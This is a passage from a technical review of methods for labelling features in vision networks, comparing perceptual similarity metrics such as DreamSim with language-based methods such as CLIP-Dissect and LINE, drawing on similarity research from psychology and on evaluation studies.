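Tversky explains this by treating each object as a set of properties and defining the similarity of a to b as

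S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

The first term covers the properties that a and b share, the second covers those only a has, and the third covers those only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of properties is, and θ, α and β are weights. People focus on the thing they are comparing, so α is usually larger than β. Suppose f is 5 for the shared properties, 1 for those unique to a and 3 for those unique to b. If θ is 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.4, the similarity of a to b is 3.0, but the similarity of b to a is 2.2.

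Asymmetry is probably a minor problem for labelling, because the comparison always runs from the feature's image to the reference image, and Tversky accepts that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings. But Tversky's model suggests that extra detail in the reference image should count for less than extra detail in the feature's image, and the metrics treat both the same.

Which image people judge most similar to another can depend on the other options. Tversky showed people a drawing of a neutral face and asked which of three other faces was most similar to it. Every group saw the same frowning face and the same smiling face, but the third face varied. When the third face smiled, 44% chose the shared frowning face and 42% the shared smiling one. When it frowned, 12% chose the shared frowning face and 80% the shared smiling one. Faces with the same expression splitting the vote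 could explain part of this shift, but not all of it, because the two smiling faces in the first version drew 56% combined, still well below 80%.

Tversky's explanation is that people give more weight to properties that divide the set into natural groups. With two smiling faces present, smiling becomes the obvious way to group the pictures, and the neutral face goes with the frowning one. The size of the effect varies. In a similar test with countries, the share of people who chose Sweden as most similar to Austria fell from 49% to 14% when Norway replaced Poland among the options, but the average shift over twenty such tests was 9 percentage points.

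LPIPS and DreamSim compare images two at a time, so the distance between two images doesn't depend on which others are shown with them. This is a handicap in interpreting a feature, because the other top-activating images are the best evidence of which similarity matters. A person who sees zebras, striped shirts and a pedestrian crossing together notices the stripes and starts to disregard everything else. With either metric, adding the crossing can't change how much stripes count in comparing a zebra with a shirt.

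Comparison can change what people see in a picture. Medin and colleagues drew shapes with two possible readings. One had three or four prongs, depending on whether a bump counted as a prong. Each of 24 students compared the ambiguous shape with either a clear three-pronged object or a clear four-pronged one, and listed their similarities and differences. On average, 15.75 descriptions per set of drawings fitted the reading suggested by the other object, and 4.86 fitted the opposite reading. LPIPS and DreamSim compute each image's activations before comparing it with another, so a shape has the same representation in every pair.

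These drawings were deliberately ambiguous, though. With unambiguous drawings, the students mostly mentioned properties that distinguished the two objects. Most photographs of zebras have one obvious interpretation, so the result from the ambiguous drawings matters mainly for features that respond to textures and odd fragments.

### Similar to one thing, but probably another

An experiment by the psychologist Lance Rips, in *Similarity, Typicality, and Categorization* (1989), separates similarity from category membership. Rips asked people to imagine a round object about three inches across, a size between a quarter (the American coin) and a small pizza. People judged it more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza. Pizzas come in many sizes, but the mint makes every quarter the same size, so a three-inch quarter is nearly impossible.

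The people in the experiment could draw on their knowledge of how much each category varies, as well as on similarity. Nearest-reference assignment ignores this variation when it compares raw distances. An image could be slightly closer to a very uniform category, such as stop signs, than to a varied one, such as lamps, and still be much more likely to show a lamp.

A simple correction is to divide each distance by the typical spread within the category. Suppose quarters are one inch across and typically vary by a hundredth of an inch, while pizzas average twelve inches and typically vary by four. The three-inch object is 2 inches from the quarter and 9 from the average pizza, but dividing by the spread changes these distances to 200 and 2.25, which makes the object closer to the pizza. Rips's result therefore counts against using raw distance, but not necessarily against methods that combine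 distance with knowledge of the categories. However, this correction only accounts for variation that shows up in the reference images, and can't supply other knowledge about a category, such as what its members are for.

### How closely looks follow meaning

Whether images that share a meaning look alike depends a good deal on the category. In *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, Deselaers and Ferrari (2011) examined more than nine million photographs in 14,791 categories. They described each photograph by GIST, a list of 960 numbers for the strength of edges at different angles and scales in each part of the picture, and measured how far a category's photographs typically lie from the category's average.

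Images in narrower categories looked more alike, but not by much. The average spread fell from 0.25 for broad categories near the top of ImageNet's hierarchy to 0.20 for very specific ones nine levels further down. When Deselaers and Ferrari cropped the photographs to the objects, it fell from 0.27 to 0.18.

They also looked for the one photograph that best represents each category. The average distance from this photograph to the others was 0.13 for rift valleys and 0.15 for Atlantic mantas, but 0.82 for grates. The categories with the worst representatives were man-made things that are defined by their function and can take almost any form. A feature that responds to grates of all kinds would get a poor coherence score under a measure like GIST, even though "grate" is the right label.

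To compare looks with meaning across categories, Deselaers and Ferrari used distances in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. The distance between categories S and T is

D(S, T) = 2 log p(C) − log p(S) − log p(T)

where C is the most specific category that contains both, and p is the share of all images that a category covers. If S and T each cover 1% of the images and C covers 10%, the distance is about 4.6 with natural logarithms. If the only category containing both is the whole collection, it is about 9.2. In ImageNet, carnivores are 3.87 from primates and 9.04 from fish.

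Average visual distance grew steadily with the semantic distance between categories, which is good evidence that the two are linked. For cropped objects, however, the curve flattened at large semantic distances, where all pairs of categories looked about equally different. So visual similarity can help to tell a dog from a fish, but it can't be used to show that a dog has more in common with a fish than with a motorbike.

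It is also much easier to find a trend in averages than to judge two particular images reliably. In a separate test, Deselaers and Ferrari used visual distance to decide whether two photographs belonged to the same everyday category, such as dogs or cars. GIST distance reached an AUC of 0.674, where guessing gives 0.5. Training the distance on labelled pairs from other categories raised this only to 0.677.

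Because most pairs of images show different things, even a moderately accurate distance gives mostly false matches. In this test, only 1.8% of the pairs shared a category. At the threshold where matching and non-matching pairs have the same error rate, GIST classified 62.8% of each correctly. It would accept about 1,440 of the 2,295 matching pairs and about 47,400 of the 127,500 others, so only 3% of the accepted pairs would share a category. A stricter threshold or a better metric would raise that figure, but the imbalance grows with the number of labels.

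Deselaers and Ferrari got better results by using a labelled reference set. They found the 400 ImageNet photographs nearest to each of the two images, counted how many came from each category, and compared the counts. This raised the AUC to 0.747, although they still used GIST to find the neighbours. Two images of the same kind of thing can look quite different and still have neighbours from the same categories.

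*Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) compared the semantic and visual similarity of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs. It averaged five measures of semantic similarity, all based on WordNet, and separately averaged five measures of visual similarity, which included pixel differences, SSIM, GIST and the mistakes of trained classifiers. The rank correlation between the two averages was 0.23. A baseline that distinguishes only "same category" from "different category" had a correlation of 0.17 with visual similarity.

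The link is stronger than the small gap between 0.23 and 0.17 makes it look. Only 100 of the 10,000 pairs match a category with itself, and even if those pairs topped both rankings, they would add about 0.03 to the correlation, so most of the 0.23 must come from pairs of different categories. The correlation is still weak and would be little help in choosing a label.

One reason may be that "visual similarity" covers several different things. The five semantic measures agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.89, partly because they all used the same hierarchy. The five visual measures had an average correlation of only 0.17. This illustrates Goodman's complaint, since pixel differences and a classifier's mistakes measure likeness in quite different respects.

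Brust and Denzler give examples of both ways the proxy can fail. An orchid and a sunflower are both flowers but look little alike. The three strongest mismatches in their results each pair forests with an animal. WordNet places the two categories far apart, but the photographs look alike because the animals usually appear against a forest-like background. Brust and Denzler attribute part of the mismatch to reducing a photograph to a single noun. "A deer standing in a forest" and "a forest of trees and bushes" are fairly similar descriptions, while "deer" and "forest" are not. If a feature responds to woodland, its closeness to deer photographs is correct, and the error comes from labelling those photographs only "deer".

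### What the nearest neighbours show

Average distances between categories give little information about the nearest images, which are the ones a labelling method would use. Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2024) tested the nearest images directly in *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts*. They collected up to 25 Bing search results for each of about 500 very concrete nouns, such as "banana", and 500 very abstract ones, such as "accountability". For every image, they found the 25 most similar images in the whole collection and counted how many came from a search for the same noun.

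| Way of comparing images | Neighbours sharing a concrete noun | Neighbours sharing an abstract noun |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.96% | 0.68% |
| GIST | 1.88% | 0.55% |
| Detected objects | 3.19% | 2.25% |
| SimCLR, a network trained without labels | 1.49% | 0.65% |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet | 26.44% | 2.83% |

Picking neighbours at random would give about 0.1%, so all of these measures do better than chance. For concrete nouns, the vision transformer is far better than the rest, but roughly three quarters of the nearest neighbours it picks still belong to another noun. Since each noun has about as many images as the test has neighbours, an image's neighbours also include about a quarter of the images for its noun.

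Abstract nouns do much worse, and a better metric may not fix this. Tater and colleagues found that people picture "equality" in many ways, and that some pictures of abstract ideas just show the written word. When they asked people to describe a picture of six coloured hands that illustrated "equality", 27 of 39 responses mentioned the colours. Concrete nouns also cause problems. Bananas may be on a tree or a table, a search for "office" returns stills from a television series, and "cone" has several senses.

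The test is somewhat harsh as a guide to labelling. A neighbour counts as wrong even if its noun is closely related, and search results contain many loosely relevant pictures. Tater and colleagues also didn't test LPIPS or DreamSim. DreamSim might well do better than the vision transformer, because its networks are larger and two of them learned from captions.

### A model that had never seen an object

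A model can come close to human similarity judgements without being trained on images of real objects. In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers only on abstract shapes and textures generated by short computer programs. They compared these models with one trained the same way on Places, a collection of real scenes. The table shows the models' agreement with people on NIGHTS and their accuracy at classifying photographs by their nearest labelled neighbours.

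| Training images | NIGHTS | ImageNet | Flowers | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | 82.4% | 35.4% | 71.9% | 24.0% |
| Real scenes (Places) | about 83.3% | 47.3% | 59.5% | 19.1% |

The two models are less than one percentage point apart on NIGHTS but 12 points apart on ImageNet, where a model trained on ImageNet itself reaches 68.9%. So two models can be about equally good at judging similarity but differ a lot in how often their nearest neighbours have the right label. This makes sense because a model can choose between two teapots in a NIGHTS triplet without recognizing them as teapots.

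Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace the gap to how the models represent the parts of an object. Training teaches a model to give similar representations to different pieces of the same image. The hub and spokes of a wheel often appear together in photographs of bicycles, so a model trained on photographs learns to represent them alike even though they look different. A model trained on patterns does not learn this. In one mistake, it treated the metal body, dial and pointer of a weighing scale as separate things, and the nearest neighbour it found had similar-looking regions but belonged to another category.

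On flowers and birds, though, the model trained on patterns beat the one trained on scenes, by 12 and 5 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the scene model uses capacity for associations that don't help identify species. Colour and pattern often distinguish species, so looks alone can be enough to choose the right label. Even 35.4% on ImageNet is high for a model trained without photographs, since guessing among a thousand categories would give 0.1%.

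### What tuning does to information about categories

If judging similarity and recognising categories are partly separate skills, training a network on one might harm the other. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned five vision models and DreamSim's three-network ensemble on NIGHTS. They tested how well a simple classifier could recover categories from each model's embeddings before and after tuning.

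On seven collections of natural images, tuning lowered accuracy in 35 of 42 comparisons. Five of the seven gains were on photographs of house numbers, where the categories are digits. The losses were mostly modest. For DreamSim's three networks together, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 91.9% on breeds of cats and dogs, and from 84.3% to 81.4% on textures. OpenCLIP on its own fell further on the breeds, from 90.4% to 83.7%.

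These figures may not show the full effect on labelling. A trained classifier can give more weight to the category information that remains, while a distance uses the embedding as it is. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that performance drops on fine-grained tasks because images that look alike may belong to different categories. Tuning on NIGHTS rewards a model for placing such images close together in the embedding.

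Tuned models improved at other tasks. They did better in 35 of 36 object-counting comparisons, probably because many NIGHTS triplets vary in the number of items. They were also better at matching a customer's photograph of a garment to the same garment in a shop's pictures. The share of correct first matches rose from 13.5% to 23.4% for DreamSim's three networks.

In the test closest to labelling, each model found the three labelled images most similar to a new picture, and a second model that takes both images and text as input used them to classify the picture. The images found by the tuned models led to better answers on all four tasks. But the tasks were reading house numbers, grading eye scans, judging scenes from a video game and locating a shape, so none involved naming kinds of objects.

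Sundaram and colleagues also tuned models on the odd-one-out judgements in THINGS, which are about meaning, but this didn't solve the problem. It made the models worse at counting and at finding garments, and it lowered DINO's accuracy on the classification tasks tested.

### How much meaning similarity already contains

Defenders of the proxy can reply that people mix looks and meaning when they judge similarity. Brust and Denzler concede this, and they left out metrics modelled on human judgement because such metrics might already include meaning. The weak correlation they found is therefore evidence about crude visual measures, and a metric built from human judgements could do better.

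The odd-one-out judgements in THINGS support the reply. Just 49 dimensions account for 1.46 million of these judgements, on pictures of 1,854 objects, almost as well as the noise in the data allows. Some dimensions concern colour or shape, but many concern what the object is, such as an animal or food. Networks can predict the dimensions from the pictures alone. For 48 kinds of object outside the original set, similarity scores from eight networks combined correlated at 0.90 with human judgements. Versions of CLIP were the best single predictors.

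That success was mostly in telling broad categories apart. When all the pictures came from one category, such as furniture or vegetables, the correlation never exceeded 0.54. LPIPS and DreamSim were not trained on these judgements. The reply shows that a similarity metric can capture meaning, but not how much of it these two capture.

A perceptual metric may match meaning better because its network has already learned the categories, which blurs the line between the metric and a classifier. In Tater and colleagues' comparison, the only measure that did well on concrete nouns was the vision transformer, which had learned from ImageNet's category labels. Brust and Denzler likewise found that the mistakes of trained classifiers followed WordNet better than their combined visual measure did, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.23 respectively. Training on categories is fine for a researcher who only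 wants correct labels, but it weakens the claim that the labels come from how the images look.

Many everyday names do follow appearance, especially shape. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adult showed children an object and asked for another. When the adult called the object a "wug" and asked for another wug, the children relied more on shape and less on size or texture. By age three, children apparently expect a noun to go with a shape. Deselaers and Ferrari found that a single photograph represents categories such as cats and buses well. Appearance is a sensible guide to naming features that respond to things like these.

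Naming can still work for categories that vary more, because a feature's image needs only a few close neighbours with the right label. Lamps come in many forms, but a large reference set will probably include one that looks like the lamp in the image. This helps explain why accuracy kept rising as Geirhos and colleagues stored more images per category. A larger reference set doesn't improve coherence scores, which compare a feature's images only with one another, so a feature that responds to every kind of lamp may still score badly.

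## The case for labelling features through language

A semantic label consists of words, so comparing the feature with words may be the most direct way to find one. A researcher can then add candidates such as "striped", "fur texture" and "green" without collecting the labelled photographs that a reference set would require.

Language may also suit features whose images share a meaning but look different. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a feature whose top-activating images show British currency, buildings and food. A perceptual metric would probably rate this feature as incoherent because a banknote looks nothing like a meal, but the label "British" describes all of the images.

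Researchers describe images in words in two main ways. They can use a model that represents images and text in the same space and find the text closest to the images, or they can show the images to a multimodal language model and ask for a description.

### Matching images to words

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training moves an image's vector towards the vector of its caption and away from those of other captions. The cosine similarity between an image's vector and a phrase's vector then indicates how well the phrase fits the image.

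To label a feature this way, a researcher follows four steps:

1. Choose a vocabulary of candidate labels and compute the text embedding of each.
2. Compute the image embeddings of the feature's top-activating images.
3. Score each candidate by how similar its embedding is to those of the images.
4. Assign the candidate with the highest score.

CLIP-Dissect, a method from 2023, is an early example and still a common baseline. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a newer one, SemanticLens, which averages the embeddings of the K top-activating images into a single vector:

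ϑ = (1/K) Σ φ(xₖ)

Here φ(xₖ) is the embedding of image xₖ. The label is the candidate t with the largest dot product ⟨ϑ, φ(t)⟩. A researcher can also type "stripes" and retrieve the features closest to that word.

This is nearest-reference assignment with phrases in place of reference images, and it has some of the same weaknesses. Without a threshold, it returns a label even when no phrase fits well. It can also label a feature with something else that the top-activating images have in common. If a feature responds to cobwebs and nearly all of its top images include a spider, "spider" will get a high score.

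*Sparse CLIP* avoids the matching step by training a model whose features respond to both images and words. Each feature is named by the words that activate it most strongly, out of a vocabulary of 98,619. For most features, the top words and images agreed well. For the "British" feature, however, the words were mostly city names, so someone still had to think of the general term. The method also requires a specially trained model, so it can't label the features of an existing one.

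### How contrasting images change the label

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* extends SemanticLens to deal with the spider problem. For each top-activating image, the method finds the most similar image, by CLIP embedding, among those that activate the feature less than average. The partner of a spider on its web might be a spider on a leaf. Whatever the two pictures share can't explain why only one of them activates the feature, so the method subtracts it:

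v = φ(x⁺) − γ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩φ(x⁻)

The embeddings of the activating image x⁺ and its partner x⁻ both have length 1. The constant γ sets the strength of the subtraction, from nothing at 0 to everything in the partner's direction at 1. The method adds up the results for all pairs, weighting each by how strongly x⁺ activates the feature, and chooses the label whose embedding has the largest dot product with the sum.

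Suppose embeddings had only two components, one for webs and one for spiders. A picture of a spider on its web might be (0.6, 0.8) and its partner (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "spider" scores higher than "web", 0.8 to 0.6. The dot product of the two embeddings is 0.8, so with γ = 1 the result is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), and "web" scores higher, 0.6 to 0. With γ = 0.5, "web" still scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4.

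The contrastive method labelled one sparse autoencoder feature "spider web", while other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". One of the images that activate the feature most strongly shows a web with no spider, which supports the "spider web" label.

The subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them suppressed everything to do with animals, and the label became "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant". Full subtraction also did badly on a model of skin lesions, where the CLIP embeddings of the activating and contrasting images were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

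Contrasting images can also help produce the candidate labels. The researchers showed a multimodal model nine activating images of a feature and asked for three concepts they share. In another condition, they added nine contrasting images and asked for concepts missing from those. For 200 features, the number of distinct labels among the 600 answers rose from 390 to 529. One feature's activating images showed women in varied settings, and its contrasting images mostly showed men. When the model was given both sets, its answers were consistently about women and no longer about the activities in the pictures.

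### Three measures and a modest gain

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* evaluates labels in three ways:

- Activation on generated pictures: an image generator draws the label, and the score is the feature's average activation on these pictures as a percentage of its highest activation in the dataset.
- AUC: the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the feature more than a random photograph does.
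- Simulation correlation: SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, rates how well the label fits each of many real photographs, and the score is the correlation between these ratings and the feature's activations.

The researchers tested 200 units from each of two convolutional networks and two sparse autoencoders, choosing those with the highest average activation. The table gives the averages when all methods used the same list of labels, the names of ImageNet's roughly 21,000 categories. The Linear Explanations method fits labels to a feature's activations over the whole dataset, not just its top images.

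| Method | Activation on generated pictures | AUC | Simulation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 0.81 | 0.233 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 40.9% | 0.87 | 0.242 |

The contrastive method rose to 45.0% on generated pictures, and SemanticLens to 39.6%, when the candidate list also included the multimodal model's proposals from both sets of images. The contrastive method leads SemanticLens, its predecessor, by about five percentage points with either list. On real photographs its lead is only about 0.01, and Linear Explanations does better. That comparison isn't neutral, though, because Linear Explanations learns from the same kind of soft labels used to score it.

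### Asking a multimodal model

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) labelled features with language. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP embeddings of small image patches, so they could see where in an image a feature was active. For each feature, they collected the top-activating images, masked them to mark the active regions, and had GPT-4o write a short description. They used the descriptions only to help people read the results. Their main analysis, which looks for biases in image datasets, uses the activations without the descriptions.

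The mask directs attention to the right part of the picture without removing the rest, which may be safer than cropping. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) tested an older method that captions cropped images, and they blame the crops for vague labels such as "various perched creatures". They question whether cropping should be used to analyse neurons at all, a concern that could also apply to the cropping step in distance-based labelling.

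LINE labels a neuron by proposing descriptions and testing them. It starts with ten ImageNet categories and records how strongly each activates the neuron. A language model uses these scores to propose a new label, an image generator makes five images of it, and the neuron's average activation on those images becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, LINE makes one last attempt at a more general label. For one neuron, the starting categories included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and LINE produced the label "weightlifting".

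On average, the language model supplied the winning label for 25% of neurons, and the starting vocabulary supplied the rest. So a fixed list of a thousand categories often lacks the best available label. But the loop can also start from categories unrelated to the feature, which Zaigrajew and colleagues think is why it missed one for graduation attire. With a polysemantic neuron, the loop may refine one meaning and never find the others.

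A text-only language model can do this if another model first captions the images, as in Chiaburu and colleagues' procedure for testing descriptions. Randomly shuffling the captions reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activations from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carry useful information. In a small survey, the language model's predictions were more accurate than people's for both features tested, with correlations of 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. However, most words in the descriptions were generic, and results for two easily named features are weak evidence about harder ones.

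### Measures that favour the wrong label

Whether these results show that the labels are right depends on the measure. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets. Of six test images, it is active for the two dogs and the cat, but not for the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. A measure that checks only whether the activating images fit the label gives "animal" a perfect score, the same as "pet". "Dog" also gets a perfect score if the measure checks only whether images that fit the label activate the neuron. A good measure should score "pet" higher than both.

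Two checks test whether a measure penalises labels that are too specific or too general. The first removes the mark from a random half of the images marked as showing the right concept, which imitates a label that is too specific. The second marks random additional images until the number of marked images has doubled, which imitates a label that is too general. A measure passes a check if its score nearly always falls. Only five of 18 measures passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (the share of all active or marked images that are both), and the area under the precision-recall curve.

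The most common human evaluation fails because it shows people only a feature's top-activating images and asks whether the label fits, so marking other images as matching the label never lowers the score. Any method that uses only top-activating images, including nearest-reference assignment, has the same problem. The forced-choice test also resembles a measure that tolerates overly general labels. This is consistent with the fact that participants can pass it with either "stripes" or "black-and-white pattern" in mind.

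Measures based on generated pictures have the opposite bias. If a feature responds to all palm trees, pictures of thatch palms will activate it about as well as pictures of palms in general, so the test can't show that "thatch palm" is too narrow. Two of the three measures in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* are of this kind, and the method does best on those two. The third measure, a correlation, passes both checks, but on it the method's advantage over SemanticLens nearly disappears. The method clearly finds labels whose pictures activate a feature strongly, but there is much weaker evidence that these labels describe everything the feature responds to.

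LINE has a similar problem, since it uses generated pictures both to find its labels and to test them. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a correlation test on real photographs. LINE's average AUC was 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. It still came first overall on the added test, but its correlation was only 0.047, against 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect, so a high AUC does not guarantee a high correlation.

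### What people make of the labels

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a human evaluation that avoids the bias towards general labels. Mechanical Turk workers saw a label and 15 images and selected those that showed the concept. The images came from the whole range of activations, not just the top. The score is the correlation between the neuron's activations and the workers' answers, corrected for errors, which the researchers estimated at about 13% of answers.

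The researchers estimated that reaching the same accuracy with randomly chosen images and a simpler way of combining the workers' answers would have cost about 108,000 dollars. They cut this to 720 dollars, mainly by choosing the images that most affect the correlation. They compared five methods on 100 random neurons from each of two networks trained on ImageNet, allowing one concept per label.

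| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |

Describe-and-Dissect has a language model summarise captions of the top images. MAIA is a language-model agent that runs its own experiments, for example by editing images. INVERT chooses from the dataset's category labels. Neither Describe-and-Dissect nor MAIA beat CLIP-Dissect on both networks. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these two methods use only the strongest activations, so their labels are often too specific, and that label quality varies more from neuron to neuron. On its first run, MAIA returned no label for about 10 of the ResNet neurons and 20 of the transformer neurons. The MAIA test used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so newer language models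 might do better.

A correlation of 0.178 means that the best method's labels account for about 3% of the variation in activations. The correlation is low partly because workers make mistakes and a yes-or-no judgement can't match an activation that varies by degree. Many neurons also respond to several things. In an automated version of the test on ResNet-50, replacing the single best category with a weighted list of about four raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.29.

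These figures can't be converted into a share of wrong labels, because there is no agreed correlation above which a label counts as correct. FALCON, an earlier contrastive method, gives a rough indication. According to *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's criteria for a concise description.

### A texture with no common name

A feature might respond to a mesh of irregular cells divided by thin lines. Its top-activating images might show a giraffe's coat, dried mud, crazy paving and a dragonfly's wing. English has no everyday word for this pattern.

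Matching the images to a list of category names will probably produce "giraffe", "dragonfly" or something vague. Contrasting images of antelopes and smooth mud would help remove the animals and the landscape, but the list must still contain a phrase for what remains. A multimodal model could supply one, such as "network of irregular cells". This phrase is accurate, but it might also lead a reader to expect the feature to respond to honeycomb or chain-link fencing.

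With a perceptual metric, the researcher would crop the images to the active region and measure how similar the crops are. DreamSim or DISTS might give the crops high similarity scores, and the researcher could then use the metric to find a new example, such as the veins of a leaf, without naming the pattern. But if the researcher wanted a label, the one attached to the nearest reference image would probably be "giraffe" again. The metric is therefore better than the multimodal model at grouping the images but worse at naming what they share.

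Defenders of perceptual metrics can argue that the images themselves best describe a feature like this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the related point that a concept can be a coherent, reusable unit inside a network without having a natural human description. Language methods must still put such a feature into words, and they may return the closest available phrase without indicating that it fits badly. Issa and colleagues designed their odd-one-out tests partly to avoid this requirement.

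Even when words exist, they may be too coarse. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features of language models that people had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, although the annotators' notes show that some were active in algebra and others in scientific text. Vision features may share labels less often, but when two do, a researcher could use an image metric to check whether their images differ.

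The objection that language labels come from a fixed vocabulary is weaker now that LINE and multimodal models can propose labels that aren't on any list. These labels are still limited to what words can express. But people can search for a named feature by typing a word and mention it in a written summary, which they can't do with an unnamed group of images.

### Using both

Since each approach lacks something the other has, a researcher could use a perceptual metric to organise the images and a language model to name them.

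The simplest way to combine the two methods is to score every feature's coherence with a perceptual metric, discard the low scorers and send the rest to a language model. This would save money, because MAIA cost about 65 dollars for 100 ResNet neurons and 116 dollars for 100 transformer neurons, while a metric costs almost nothing.

The evidence for such a filter is discouraging so far. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. The average MonoSemanticity score hardly changed, but scores based on human annotations were clearly lower without training, and scores on a test using edited pairs of images fell to nearly zero. A filter that scores random features about as highly as trained ones would pass many that aren't worth naming. But these results were averages over whole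 autoencoders, and the MonoSemanticity score is based on embeddings from a general image encoder. A filter that uses DreamSim and keeps only the highest-scoring features might work better.

Another combination is to split a polysemantic feature before naming it. The researcher clusters the top-activating images by the distances between them, then names each cluster separately. The neuron for cats, foxes and cars would ideally produce one cluster of animal faces and one of car bodies. SemanticLens would instead average all the embeddings, and the label closest to that average might describe neither cluster.

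*NeuronScope* (2026) applies this idea to neurons in language models. It breaks the text that activates a neuron into segments and groups them by meaning before explaining them. For one neuron in Llama 3.1, the segments formed several well-separated clusters. That supports splitting in general, but the clusters came from text embeddings, and images might not separate as cleanly.

Splitting by appearance could also break up a feature that has one meaning. The "British" feature might become separate clusters of banknotes, buildings and meals, each with a sensible name that leaves out what they share. A language model could propose a broader name from the cluster names, much like the last step of LINE. In a longer, 20-cycle run of LINE, that step supplied the best label for only about 4% of neurons.

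*Contrastive Semantic Projection* combines image distances with text, using the distances to choose contrasting images and the text to choose the label. The way it combines them matters, since on ResNet-50 the full method reached 34.4% on generated pictures, while a simpler version that subtracts each label's score on the contrasting images reached 29.6%. The image distances came from CLIP, but DreamSim could replace it and would probably choose contrasting images with a more similar layout and colour. None of these studies used LPIPS or DreamSim to filter, split or choose contrasts, so they don't show whether a metric tuned to human judgements would produce better names.

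## Does the agreement hold when people must locate or name a feature?

On single units, DreamSim's scores match human scores about as closely as the noise in the human data allows. But both sets of scores come from the forced-choice test, which people can pass without knowing what a unit responds to. If they often do, matching their scores doesn't show that a metric tracks what a feature represents. Colin and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with a control experiment, then ran two different tests in which people had to point to a feature or describe it.

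### Choosing correctly by elimination

In one forced-choice trial shown in the paper, the weakly activating reference images show corn, so the unit is clearly not a corn detector. A participant can therefore rule out the query image that matches the corn and pick the other, even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common.

For the control, Colin and colleagues took two networks from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's activation ranking, around position 25,000 of 50,000. These images carry almost no information about what activates the unit, so people who rely on them should be right half the time. Instead, 62 people were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50, and 46 were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32. Both results are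 significantly above 50%.

Elimination therefore raises scores, and does so more for one model than the other. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is about 27 points above its own, so the ranking reverses when the models are compared by their gain over baseline.

However, the reversal depends on how the scores are corrected. Subtraction favours ViT-B/32 because a lower baseline leaves more room above it. If people instead recognise the right image in a share k of the trials and do only as well as in the control in the rest, their accuracy with a baseline of b is k + (1 − k)b, so k = (accuracy − b)/(1 − b). This gives about 0.57 for both models. ResNet-50's lead disappears under either correction, but the evidence that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable is weak. The same calculation suggests that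 people did recognise the right image in more than half of the original trials, so elimination inflates the human scores but doesn't account for most of them.

### Does DreamSim take the same shortcut?

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) can also succeed by elimination, because it uses the weakly activating images too. Rearranging the formula that Zimmermann and colleagues use separates elimination from recognition:

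Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The two brackets count equally. The first measures recognition, or how much better the right query matches the strongly activating examples. The second measures elimination, or how much better the wrong query matches the weakly activating ones.

In the earlier example of the pedestrian crossing and the soup, recognition contributes 0.25 of the total difference of 0.32, and elimination contributes 0.07. Replacing the zebras and shirts with mid-ranked photographs that resemble both queries equally reduces recognition's contribution to zero and leaves the 0.07. The probability of a correct choice is then σ(0.07/0.16), or about 0.61, so the metric still does better than chance without an informative example.

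The published correlations don't show how much this matters in practice. Computing the MIS on the control trials would be one way to find out. A result near 60% for ResNet-50 and 54% for ViT-B/32 would make DreamSim an even better substitute for people on this test, but its scores would also be inflated as much as theirs.

A more useful check would be to drop the second bracket and see whether the correlation with human scores stays near 0.80. If it fell a lot, part of the agreement would come from people and DreamSim both relying on what the weak examples share. The LPIPS judge that Klindt and colleagues built compares queries only with the nine strong examples, so it can't rule out a query for resembling the weak ones. But it also uses a weaker metric and a different rule for combining similarities, so its poorer match with people may not be due to the missing comparison.

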